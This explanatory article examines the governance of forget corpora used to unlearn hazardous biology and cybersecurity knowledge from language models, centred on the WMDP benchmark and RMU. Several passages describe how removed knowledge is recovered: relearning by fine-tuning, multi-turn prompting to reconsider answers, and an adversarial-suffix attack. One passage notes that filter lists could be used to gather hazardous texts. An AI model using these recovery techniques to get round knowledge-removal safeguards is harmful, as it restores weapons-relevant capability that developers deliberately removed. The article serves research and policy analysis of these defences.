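# Governing the restricted data used to remove hazardous knowledge from AI models

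## What unlearning data is, and why releasing it is a problem

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has or shows particular knowledge but keeps its other abilities. The idea gained ground through privacy law, under which a company asked to erase a person's data must also erase that data's influence on any model it trained. More recently, researchers have applied the same techniques to knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack computer systems. To do this, they need texts that represent the knowledge they want to remove. A good collection of such texts could also help an attacker, so the people who make one have to decide whether to publish it, restrict access to it or keep it to themselves.

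A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Weapons material can end up in the training data without anyone adding it on purpose. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) note in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* that training sets contain billions of items, too many to screen thoroughly, and that they inevitably include hazardous instructions. Much of this material is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work as well as harm. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), hazardous knowledge is difficult to remove because dangerous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so a change aimed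 at one also affects the other.

Developers can take the knowledge out after training or keep it from getting in. Unlearning after training starts from a finished model and two collections of text. The forget set, or forget corpus, represents the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents the knowledge the model should keep. The developer then trains the model a little further towards a goal with two parts, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, write as

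L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Training minimises L. The first term shrinks as the model gets worse at handling the forget set. The second grows as the model's behaviour on the retain set drifts from the original, and α sets the weight given to that drift. Methods differ mostly in the first term. Gradient ascent, the simplest, rewards bad predictions on the forget texts. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which many later studies use for comparison, changes how the model processes forget texts internally. It pushes the model's intermediate numbers towards a random direction, so the later stages receive little useful information.

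Pretraining data filtering happens earlier, before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer scores each document for hazardous content and removes those with high scores, so the model never learns from them. Filtering does nothing for an existing model unless the developer retrains it from scratch, and Diamant and colleagues put the cost of a single large training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

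Neither approach is necessarily permanent, because anyone who can train the model further may be able to recover what the developer removed. Researchers call this relearning. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Four things to release or withhold

A removal project produces several things besides the forget set, and its makers can decide about each one separately.

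| Product | What it contains | What an attacker could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Full texts on the hazardous subject | Selected reading, and material for teaching the knowledge to a model |
| Test questions | Short questions with answers, which show whether a model still has the knowledge | Some facts, an outline of the topics that worry experts, and a way to measure whether relearning has worked |
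| Filter | A list of warning terms, or a classifier (a small model that scores documents) | A sorting tool, since the documents a developer throws out are those an attacker would keep |
| Treated model | The parameters after removal | Whatever knowledge survived, and a starting point for relearning |

The corpus carries the most risk because it holds the content itself. Test questions can also be risky, though they look milder, and Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. The filter's risk is the least obvious, since a list of terms gives no instructions, but someone could run it over a public text collection and read the documents it flags. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) drew their warning terms from the 24,453 documents of the WMDP biology forget corpus. The makers of that corpus share it only with registered users,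 but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues released their filtering code and models openly.

How much risk a treated model adds depends on what other models are available. If equally capable untreated models are free to download, an attacker has little reason to use the treated one.

### The dilemma

In explaining the design of their test questions, Li and colleagues said that building a dataset of truly sensitive information would itself make attackers more capable. This is the central dilemma, and it has four premises.

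1. Removal needs good examples.
2. A curated collection saves an attacker the work of selection.
3. The same texts can teach the knowledge back to a model.
4. Withholding the texts leaves removal to a few organisations and makes their results hard to check.

If all of them hold, publication helps attackers and secrecy weakens the defence. They do not hold equally well.

There is solid experimental evidence that unlearning needs good examples. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared different forget sets using the same models and methods. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, initially scored 71% on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 28% after RMU with the expert-made corpus, but still scored 71% after RMU with a set that a language model had produced from a bare request for key facts. Poor examples can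 also severely damage a model's other abilities. A simply scraped cybersecurity set lowered Mistral 7B's score on a test of school mathematics from 50% to under 5%, whereas the expert cybersecurity corpus left it at 48%.

A good example need not be especially dangerous, though. Li and colleagues used proxy data, which is less dangerous than the real target but close enough to stand in for it. They sort knowledge into three levels: general science to preserve, expert-level material such as advanced virology, and actual weapons instructions. Their corpus and questions come from the middle level, on the theory that a model without this knowledge will also lack much of the knowledge in the third. To check this, they tested two models on the 122 withheld questions and found scores similar to those on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. A developer can apparently remove some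 of the worst material without ever showing it to the model, at least as measured by multiple-choice questions. The text does not have to come from experts either. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write textbook-style passages from little more than the name of a field, and these performed nearly as well as the expert corpora in many of their tests.

Most of the texts are already public, which is an obvious objection to the second premise. The WMDP biology corpus consists of papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and the cybersecurity corpus consists of passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker can already read most of this material, but publishing the corpora also reveals which texts their makers judged relevant. According to Zhu and colleagues, the makers had to set out who might attack and how, choose the subfields that matter, find good databases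 and pick out the relevant texts. The accompanying questions alone cost more than $200,000 to develop.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND on information hazards (risks that arise from spreading true information), also describes a historical case against treating published material as harmless. In 2001 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications, and the group set up a rudimentary laboratory using methods from open journals. The planned attack never happened. The case shows that open literature can get a malicious group started, but not how much further a better selection of papers would have taken it.

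No one knows how much time a curated corpus would save an attacker. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues measured it, and the saving is probably shrinking as models get better at sorting text. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, pick relevant passages out of public collections. These passages mostly made worse forget sets than the expert corpora did, but an attacker might not need expert quality. The objection that the material is already public fails for a forget set that contains new writing, such as a clear account pieced together from scattered papers.

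The same texts can restore the knowledge almost by construction, since a forget set is a training set with the goal reversed. In *RepSelect*, a study of how to make unlearning last, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) split one pool of paraphrased biology facts into 567 texts for removing the knowledge, 282 for trying to bring it back, and a further portion for testing. Li and colleagues unlearned cybersecurity knowledge from a model, trained it further on texts about computing and security, and saw its score recover.

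Keeping the corpus secret does not prevent this, however. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which a small amount of harmless, unrelated text was enough to bring hazardous knowledge back. This can happen when unlearning suppresses the knowledge but leaves it in the parameters. If a model never learned the material, harmless text cannot restore it, and an attacker must supply it from outside. A corpus should therefore be more useful to an attacker against a well-filtered model than against a badly unlearned one. If so, it will become more useful to attackers as removal improves, which is a problem for anyone planning to publish now and reconsider later.

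Withholding unlearning data hinders research, as the field's heavy reliance on WMDP shows. As late as November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* tested a new unlearning method with the WMDP corpora as forget sets. Sondej and colleagues also drew their biology and cybersecurity forget sets from WMDP. Because many groups work from the same data, they can compare methods and test each other's claims. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that reported results depend partly on how researchers construct the target, the retained data and the recovery tests. Without the forget set, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a good score came from the method or from the data.

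Some checks are possible even when the data stays secret. Li and colleagues, for example, reported overall scores on their withheld questions without publishing any of them. But readers have to trust their account of what the questions contained, and nobody else can run the test on a new model. A few large companies may be able to manage without access because they can hire their own experts. A small developer of open-weight models probably cannot, and its models cannot be recalled once they are released.

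The case for sharing proxy material gathered from open papers, with some checks on who gets it, looks reasonable. That case is much harder to make when a collection is closer to real weapons work, or is clearer and better organised than anything already public.

### What better data cannot fix

Sharing a forget set is worth some risk only if unlearning has a benefit, and Barez and colleagues give reasons to expect less benefit than the name suggests. They separate knowledge, such as a fact or a procedure, from capability, which arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A forget set can cover the facts, but not every way a model might combine basic chemistry or ordinary programming into something harmful, and the retain set protects those basics. A model may therefore be able to rebuild a removed synthesis route or security exploit from harmless knowledge it kept. Barez and colleagues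 argue this from the nature of the problem and from other people's studies and did not run their own experiment, so how often it happens is an open question, though better reasoning presumably makes it easier.

Users can also give the model the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which had never learned the dangerous material, could still use it when it appeared in the text they were given, for instance in results from a search tool.

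Removing hazardous knowledge can itself cause harm. A model that has lost its detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in a new setting. Barez and colleagues warn that a model's safeguards may also depend on some of the knowledge that developers want to remove. For example, a model has to recognise that a request is dangerous before it can refuse it on those grounds.

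Whether knowledge is harmful also depends on who uses it. An attacker can exploit the details of a software vulnerability, while a security professional needs the same details to fix it. Li and colleagues propose that companies serve the treated model to the public and keep the original for approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, after checking their identity and intentions. That protects legitimate work, but it replaces the problem of deciding who may have the data with that of deciding who may have the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) goes further, arguing that the ability to produce a toxic molecule depends on more than the model, and that unlearning can make some unsafe outputs less likely but can't guarantee what people do with the remaining ones.

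Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning suits privacy better than weapons knowledge, because a privacy request concerns identifiable records. For hazardous capabilities, they see it as one safeguard among several. They also expect developers to need several rounds to define what a model should forget, as new ways of causing harm come to light. Whoever holds a forget set would then have to keep revising it and decide each time whether to publish the new version.

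### Where unlearning stands in 2026

The strict standard for unlearning requires the treated model to be statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the forget texts. Xu and colleagues point out that unlearning requests for language models often do not fit this standard, because nobody knows which training documents contributed to a given fact or ability. In practice, researchers test the treated model with benchmark questions about the forbidden subject and then with a broad general exam. Evaluations from 2026 show that this procedure makes unlearning look more effective than it is.

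Diamant and colleagues tested five methods on two models. On the usual test, RMU and a method called SimNPO both lowered Llama 3 8B's score on hazardous biology questions from 69% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Under the most thorough test, the score was still only 28% with RMU but rose to 60% with SimNPO. However, RMU also impaired the models' performance on harmless questions from neighbouring areas of biology. On 100 such questions at expert level, Llama's score fell from 100% to 26%. Zephyr 7B, the other model, fell from 98% to 47% on the neighbouring questions, although its score on the general exam barely changed, going from 59% to 58%. A language model wrote the neighbouring questions and no biologist checked them, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but a few bad questions are unlikely to explain drops this large.

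Even ordinary conversation can bring knowledge back. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked treated models to reconsider their answers without telling them whether they had been right. A Llama 3 model treated with Negative Preference Optimization, a common method, went from 25% to 48% on the biology questions. The RMU version stayed at 27%, but it also rarely changed an answer when told it was wrong, and Pan and Wang suspect that its stability reflects rigid behaviour more than erasure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise describes current unlearning techniques as fragile.

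Sondej and colleagues found that older unlearning methods alter the parts of a model's internal activity that hazardous and ordinary texts share, which damages general ability and makes the change easy to reverse. Their method concentrates on what is specific to the forget set. After an attempt at relearning, the remaining reduction in the probability of the forbidden answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best competing method. This is encouraging, but the ratio somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the comparison allowed every method only a very small amount of damage to general performance, and the older methods accomplish little under that limit.

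Prevention during training generally lasts longer. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on biothreat-related text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the newest results, which are less favorable to filtering alone. It tested models of up to about a billion parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At the largest size, a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Adding RMU to filtering raised the figure to 150,000. These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, since O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and scored them on questions about biological threats, but they show how much conclusions about filtering depend on the measure used.

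Glarou and Jaggi then raised the requirement to about 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times the amount for filtering alone, by suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the medical documents they had filtered out. A developer who wants this extra protection against dangerous knowledge would therefore have to keep the hazardous texts and train on them, whereas filtering alone would let the developer delete them.

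## WMDP: public questions and a corpus released on request

The consortium that built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) had to decide item by item what to publish. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, convened the project with Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. According to Li and colleagues, more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies joined them, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The consortium published a first version in March 2024, and Li and colleagues presented a revised one at a machine-learning conference that July. The revised benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It comes with forget and retain sets for biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can download the questions, but researchers have to request the biology forget set, and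 the consortium withheld another 122 biology questions.

### How the consortium built it

In early 2024, governments and the large AI companies were testing models for dangerous abilities, but mostly in private. Li and colleagues objected that these tests covered only a few specific routes to a weapon and that outsiders could not use them to develop defences. They wanted a benchmark that any researcher could run, so it had to be safe to publish.

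Much of the money appears to have come through Manifund, a website where donors called regrantors choose projects to support from a fixed budget. The research leads expected $280,000 to pay consultants and contractors for the dataset. Manifund cut this to $190,000 because the regrantors' pool had no more money. The donor was Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS and the paper's last author, who disclosed that he would also advise the project. TIME reported that CAIS and Scale AI paid the experts $200,000.

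Disclosure is probably enough for a grant of this size, but one person helped fund the dataset, advised on it and helped run the organisation that published it. The grant was for collecting data, and the project description has no item for storing the data, vetting people who request it or keeping it up to date.

The experts began with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attack might proceed. For biology, the steps run from choosing an agent through designing, building and testing it. For cybersecurity, they run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. The experts then wrote questions that an attacker would have to answer, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one for quality. They concentrated on knowledge useful for attack and mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety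 procedures, because removing it from a model would hurt legitimate users.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score automatically, but a high score is hard to interpret. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, yet research from the same period, cited by TIME, suggested that it helped would-be bioterrorists no more than the internet did. Li and colleagues accept this limitation, treating a low score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker needs and a high score as a reason to look further, since a model may know many facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

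### Questions next to the dangerous knowledge

Li and colleagues colour-code their three levels of knowledge: green for general science, yellow for specialist knowledge and red for the weapon itself. All the WMDP questions are meant to be yellow, which covers subjects such as reverse genetics (techniques for reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence) and the reverse engineering of software.

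The experts stayed in the yellow band by writing questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the knowledge they were worried about. Research that makes existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor, because someone would draw on it to develop a new virus. Neighbours matter most in chemistry, where a topic such as synthesis contains both harmless and very sensitive questions, and the experts aimed to come close to the sensitive ones without reaching them. A cyberweapon's components include a payload, a trigger and a way to infect machines, and a question can cover one of these without describing a weapon.

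Some of these relationships justify using a proxy better than others. A model that lacks a precursor or a component cannot complete the dangerous task unless the user supplies the missing piece. A neighbour is only similar in subject, so removing it helps only if the unlearning method also affects the related sensitive material. A method that does so will probably affect harmless material too.

Anjali Gopal, a SecureBio researcher and co-author of the paper, told TIME that the experts spent much of their effort finding questions that would test for dangerous knowledge and still be safe to publish. A careless question can direct readers to the worst threats. One of the published questions tests specialist knowledge that is far from what someone would need to make a weapon. It concerns a feature of the Epstein-Barr virus, a common herpesvirus, that scientists use when they study its relatives.

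The consortium was also careful about which topics it included. Li and colleagues write that an open benchmark cannot list every area of dual-use biology, and they added nothing beyond the historical cases on the release of pandemic agents. A model could therefore do badly on WMDP and still know a good deal about a subject that the consortium considered too sensitive to name, and outsiders have no way of checking how much.

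### What the reviewers took out

The consortium asked its experts to flag any question they considered sensitive, based on their own assessment of the risks, and immediately dropped the flagged questions. Most of the concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two additional experts checked every question in those subjects for sensitive information. Cybersecurity questions did not get this extra check.

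Outside lawyers then helped assess the benchmark against two sets of US export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items and related technical data, and the Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Both sets of rules can apply to information as well as hardware, so publishing a dataset can raise the same legal questions as shipping a product.

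The review reasonably leaned towards caution. One expert's objection was enough to exclude a question, and losing a harmless question matters little when thousands remain. But the experts judged by their own models of risk, with no common threshold that others could apply later. They also reviewed questions one at a time, whereas the worry about a curated collection is what it reveals as a whole. According to *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a March 2024 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, only the export-control assessment covered the entire benchmark. Li and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP might serve as a roadmap for misuse and offer the review as their answer, but reviewing single questions is less likely to catch a roadmap formed by many questions together than a single dangerous fact.

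The revised benchmark also has 489 fewer questions than the March 2024 version, which had 4,157. The cuts were 247 questions in biology, 238 in cybersecurity and 4 in chemistry. Whatever the reasons for the cuts, anyone who had downloaded the first version could keep the removed questions, so a reviewer's decision to withhold a question works only if it is made before release.

The consortium kept the 122 sensitive biology questions as a test set. This is slightly inconsistent with the rest of the design, since the Center for AI Safety had explained that gathering truly hazardous information is itself risky because someone could leak or steal it. A set of 122 short questions poses a much smaller risk than a corpus of weapons instructions, but its holders still have to protect it for as long as it exists.

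### Two forget sets and one form

The experts used the PubMed papers in the biology forget set to generate the questions. There are about 19 papers for each public biology question, so most of them probably describe the field more than they supply particular answers. The matching retain set samples papers from general biology, leaving out everything in the forget set and using keywords to exclude the topics of the questions.

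The cybersecurity forget set is smaller, at about 1,000 documents, and the team built it differently. They searched GitHub for terms related to hacking, then had Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive operations. They instructed the model to give high scores to passages with enough detail for a reader to carry out an attack and low scores to those that merely discussed the subject, and they kept only passages rated 9 or 10. An attacker compiling a reading list would want to use much the same rule, and any capable model can now apply it.

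SecureBio runs the request form for the biology corpus. As of November 2025, applicants had to give their name, email address and institutional affiliations, and list every collaborator who might have access, with their affiliations. Academic researchers also had to name their principal investigator, the senior scientist responsible for the project. People without an institution could enter "N/A". By submitting the request, applicants agreed not to distribute the data beyond their listed collaborators without explicit permission. The form gave an email address to contact if the dataset had not arrived within 24 hours.

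The opening page of the form had no field for the purpose of the research, proof of identity or how the applicant would store the files. The promise covered passing the data on, but not deleting it after the project or reporting a theft. SecureBio's staff may look applicants up before sending anything, though a one-day turnaround leaves time to confirm little more than that the person and university exist. Controlled access usually means that someone checks recipients' identity, purpose or security before releasing the data. Going by its opening page, this form does little more than record who requested it.

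Such light control can still be reasonable. The papers are already in PubMed, they come from the yellow band, and a slower process would have produced fewer of the comparable results that made WMDP useful. The form also creates a record of who has the data, discourages idle downloading and keeps the collection off the open web, where automated programs that gather training data would pick it up. It would not stop a determined attacker, who could invent an affiliation or reassemble many of the papers by searching PubMed for the subjects of the public questions. That may be acceptable for this corpus, but the same form would be inadequate for data that an attacker could not find elsewhere.

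Oddly, the request form covers only biology. The biology corpus consists of scientific papers, most of which an attacker would find tedious, whereas the selection rule for the cybersecurity corpus explicitly favoured usable instructions. The consortium evidently feared pandemics more than computer intrusions. That ranking is defensible, but it means the terms of access depend more on the subject of the texts than on their content.

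The biology corpus now also has a page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, where registered users can obtain it. In June 2026, CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* collection on the site listed the corpus with about 24,500 rows and 565 downloads, last updated on 29 May 2025. The questions had about 25,700 downloads, 45 times as many. These figures suggest that far more users measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP than try to remove it, although they are not counts of people, since Hugging Face normally counts downloads over the past month and includes automated ones.

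*SHRED*, a May 2026 study of a new unlearning method, still describes the corpora as "release-controlled", but every group that obtained the biology papers has a full copy on its own machines, which CAIS and SecureBio cannot recall. If a copy appeared on a public site, they could trace it to a recipient only if they had marked each copy differently. Material derived from WMDP also circulates openly. O'Brien and colleagues published filtering code that relies on terms from the biology papers, and Sondej and colleagues posted a set of forget texts based on the public questions.

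### RMU and its cost to virology

The consortium also needed to show that someone could use its data to remove knowledge, and for this it developed RMU. The method works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next as it processes a text. Before training begins, the developer picks a layer and a random direction u, which then stays fixed. The two parts of the training goal are

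L_forget = average over forget texts of ‖h_new(x) − c · u‖²

L_retain = average over retain texts of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

Here h_new(x) stands for the activations that text x produces at the chosen layer of the model being trained, and h_old(x) for those in an unmodified copy. The constant c sets how far the activations must move. Training lowers L_forget by making every hazardous text produce nearly the same activations, c · u. The developer updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory and makes the method practical for large models.

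An earlier variant, called CUT, used a direction meant to push the model towards a novice's understanding of a subject. The team gave the model two prompts, one describing it as a novice and the other as an expert, and took the difference between the resulting activations. RMU uses a random direction instead, so it only has to scramble the model's activations on hazardous texts and does not depend on the model representing what a novice would know.

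For the retain set, Li and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia text instead of the general biology papers they had collected, because they found that retain texts too similar to the forget set retaught the model some of the removed knowledge. This choice helps with forgetting but does little to protect harmless biology near the forget set.

RMU lowered the score of Yi-34B, an open-weight model from 2023, on the WMDP biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly nine-tenths of its margin above chance. But its score on the virology section of MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, also fell, from 57.2% to 22.3%, slightly below chance. That section covers introductory virology, which belongs to the green knowledge that the consortium wanted to keep.

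An average over the whole exam hides this. If all 57 subjects count equally, a loss of 35 points in one of them lowers the overall score by only 0.6 points. CUT, RMU's predecessor, had the same weakness in cybersecurity. It lowered Yi-34B's score on the exam's computer security section from 84% to 46%, while the overall score fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. Li and colleagues reported these losses and called for more precise methods. Even so, CUT did much better than the alternatives they tried in 2024, which either left most of the hazardous knowledge in place or damaged the model much more widely. In 2026, Diamant and colleagues found similar damage to knowledge of neighbouring areas of biology in other models, so the problem persists beyond the models on which the consortium first measured it.

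The consortium also released forget sets for harmless subjects, drawn from openly licensed textbooks on economics, law and physics. Researchers can practise on these without access restrictions. Unlearning shows the same lack of precision here. Using RMU to unlearn law lowered Zephyr 7B's score on law questions from 56.7% to 27.8%, but it also lowered the score on jurisprudence, which was supposed to be preserved, from 71.3% to 37.0%. For work on precision, such substitutes seem nearly as informative as hazardous texts. However, researchers have shown little interest in them. The Hugging Face page for these sets showed 179 downloads in June 2026, about a third of the figure for the biology forget set. One likely reason is that developers can infer little from a good result on law about whether unlearning would also remove biological weapons knowledge.

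The early evidence that RMU removes knowledge was encouraging but limited. Li and colleagues used an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that will make the model answer a question when added to it. The attack succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps. Against the version treated with CUT, it produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. The experiment used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. At the time, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told TIME that it is easy to test whether a model answers a question and harder to know whether the information is truly gone.

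Further training brought the cybersecurity knowledge back, so anyone who releases a forget set with an open-weight treated model also provides a way to reverse the treatment. CAIS's Hugging Face collection lists treated versions of three models alongside the corpora. This does little harm, because the untreated originals are also free to download.

The consortium designed RMU mainly for models that stay on a company's own servers. The Center for AI Safety suggested that such a company could reapply unlearning after letting customers train a model further, to remove any hazardous knowledge that had returned. The company would need access to a forget set each time. Because RMU helps most when the developer controls the model, the small open-weight developers who most need a shared corpus get the least lasting protection from using it with RMU.

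### The private questions as a check on the proxy

The approach depends on yellow questions being a proxy for more hazardous knowledge. Zephyr 7B and Yi-34B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, so Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous biology knowledge.

This evidence is useful but weaker than it may seem. With 122 questions, chance alone can shift a score by about eight percentage points in either direction, so the comparison would reveal only a large difference. The private questions also came from the same project and threat models as the published ones, and have the same format. Success on them shows that unlearning works on somewhat more sensitive questions, but not that it removes knowledge of complete instructions for a weapon, which no multiple-choice question contains.

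The damage to virology could also explain the result. A method that reduces a model to guessing on introductory virology will almost certainly do the same on sensitive virology, even if the public questions were poorly chosen. Testing the proxy itself would require a more precise method that removes the public material and leaves neighbouring knowledge intact. If the private scores still fell, the case for the proxy would be much stronger.

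Before unlearning, Yi-34B correctly answered about three-quarters of the public biology questions and scored similarly on the private ones. A model that anyone could download in 2023 therefore already contained most of the knowledge that the reviewers had withheld. The secrecy mainly protects the list of facts that a group of specialists considered too sensitive to print. That list may be worth protecting, since a model can answer a question only if the user knows to ask it.

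A model's score on the private questions would also show whether its good or bad results on the public ones are genuine. This check has probably become more useful with time, because the public questions have been on the web since CAIS last updated them in April 2024, and developers can train on them by accident or on purpose.

### How much the corpus matters

There would be less reason to compile sensitive texts if the corpus did not have to contain the answers to the questions. *SHRED* includes a rough test of how closely the corpus matches the questions. The researchers searched the corresponding forget set for the longer words from each correct answer and found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They then read the first five cybersecurity matches and judged four to be coincidences. In one, "special" in an answer about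 passwords had matched "specially" in a passage about memory on Android phones.

*SHRED* estimates that the corpus could teach the answers to only 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five examples cannot support a figure that exact, and one-fifth of 46.1% is about 9%. The broader point is still convincing. RMU reduces the cybersecurity score to nearly the level of guessing with a corpus that apparently lacks most of the answers, so it must be suppressing the field as a whole. Li and colleagues set out to do something like this, removing a whole area of knowledge using limited samples. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method. It uses the cybersecurity forget set to redirect Zephyr 7B's activations while the model is running, without changing any parameters. The cybersecurity score drops from 43.1% to 26.5%,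 while the general exam score changes by less than one point.

By contrast, the method in *SHRED*, which targets the content of the texts themselves, lowered the cybersecurity score by only about 3 to 5 points. Anyone deciding what data to collect therefore faces a trade-off. Fairly mild texts can be enough to suppress a whole field, but harmless knowledge is lost too. Removing particular facts spares more of the neighbouring knowledge, but someone has to write those facts down.

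Sondej and colleagues selected 189 of the public biology questions with short answers and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, restate each tested fact in simple sentences. They found that leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the damage to the rest of the model, and they urge others to build forget sets that contain only the essential harmful content. This is good engineering advice, but it makes the access problem worse, because such a forget set would contain little besides sensitive facts, while a PubMed paper also includes pages of methods and references. Posting the set did limited harm here because the facts came from questions that were already public. Applying the same method to the 122 private questions would produce a far more sensitive file.

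Work of this kind also avoids the request form, because it uses the public questions as the unlearning data. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) goes further and needs no corpus of hazardous text. It randomly splits the WMDP questions in each subject into four parts. One part (20%) helps locate the knowledge in the model, two parts (30% each) help remove it, and the last part (20%) is the final test.

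Li and colleagues published chemistry questions but did not try to unlearn the subject, because they doubted that the benefits would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. According to TIME, they thought dangerous knowledge was harder to separate from ordinary knowledge in chemistry than in the other fields, and had less potential for harm. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) left chemistry out of its tests because no chemistry forget set was publicly available. Two years later, *Where, What, and How to Forget* included chemistry among its unlearning targets, using the 408 public questions as its data.

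## Forget sets written by language models

The WMDP forget sets cover hazardous knowledge only in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone who wants to remove another kind has to find suitable texts. A language model could write them instead. If these texts worked as well as an expert corpus, developers could produce forget sets on demand and there would be no restricted collection to guard.

### From a keyword to a textbook

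In 2025 Zhu and colleagues built a pipeline that generates a forget set from only the name of a field, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini writes the text in three steps, and a program trims the result.

1. The model names ten subfields.
2. For each subfield, it lists 20 key points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. This gives 800 points.
3. It writes five textbook chapters on each point, or 4,000 in total.
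4. The program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

The branching adds variety, because a model that gets the same request thousands of times tends to repeat itself. It also keeps much of the text mild. A quarter of the points are for elementary school pupils, and the instructions ask for an "age-appropriate" book. The paper prints two biosecurity passages as examples. One recommends involving indigenous peoples in decisions, and the other discusses health customs such as drinking tea.

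The team compared these textbooks with the WMDP corpora on two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using three unlearning methods. Besides RMU, they used Representation Rerouting (RR), which also works on the model's internal activations, and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which changes the probabilities the model gives to its next words. Their third subject was the Harry Potter novels, with excerpts from the books in place of an expert corpus. They rated each result by its utility,

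U = −½F + ½R

where F is the percentage change in the model's score on the forbidden subject and R is the average percentage change on three tests of general ability. A treatment that cut the forbidden score by 60% and general ability by 10% would get 25. Each average below covers six combinations of model and method.

| Subject | Average utility, expert corpus or original text | Average utility, synthetic textbook | Combinations in which the textbook did better |
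|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 22.4 | 17.8 | 1 of 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 15.0 | 17.3 | 2 of 6 |
| Harry Potter | 15.9 | 28.1 | 6 of 6 |

Biosecurity matters most for the question of access, and the expert corpus was clearly better there. With RMU, both sets lowered Mistral's score on the WMDP questions from 68% to 31%. On Llama, however, the expert corpus lowered the score to 28%, while the textbook left it at 49%, about halfway between the original score and guessing. In cybersecurity, the textbook's average was higher because of one bad result for the expert corpus, which cut Mistral's score in school mathematics from 50% to 4% when used with RR. The Harry Potter result is the most favourable to the textbook, but the published table lists identical test scores for both sets in two of the six combinations, apparently by mistake, so readers cannot check those two wins.

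A later test produced a different ranking. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tried the same kinds of forget set on Llama 3 8B, taking their RMU and ELM settings from the earlier study. With ELM, the biology score was 32% after training on the expert corpus and 60% after training on the textbook. Zhu and colleagues had found the reverse, 57% with the expert corpus and 45% with the textbook. With RMU, the textbook this time lowered the biology score to 33%, but the model's score on the general exam fell from 64% to 45%. Each team tried many settings, and the one it chose may have mattered as much as the forget set. More than one study is therefore needed to support a claim that synthetic data matches expert data.

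Synthetic text can replace the expert corpus more easily than the expert test. Zhu and colleagues kept the three settings with the highest utility for each combination, and they calculated utility from the WMDP questions, which experts had written. A developer facing a new threat could generate a textbook from a keyword in the same way, but would have no such questions for tuning the method or checking that it had worked.

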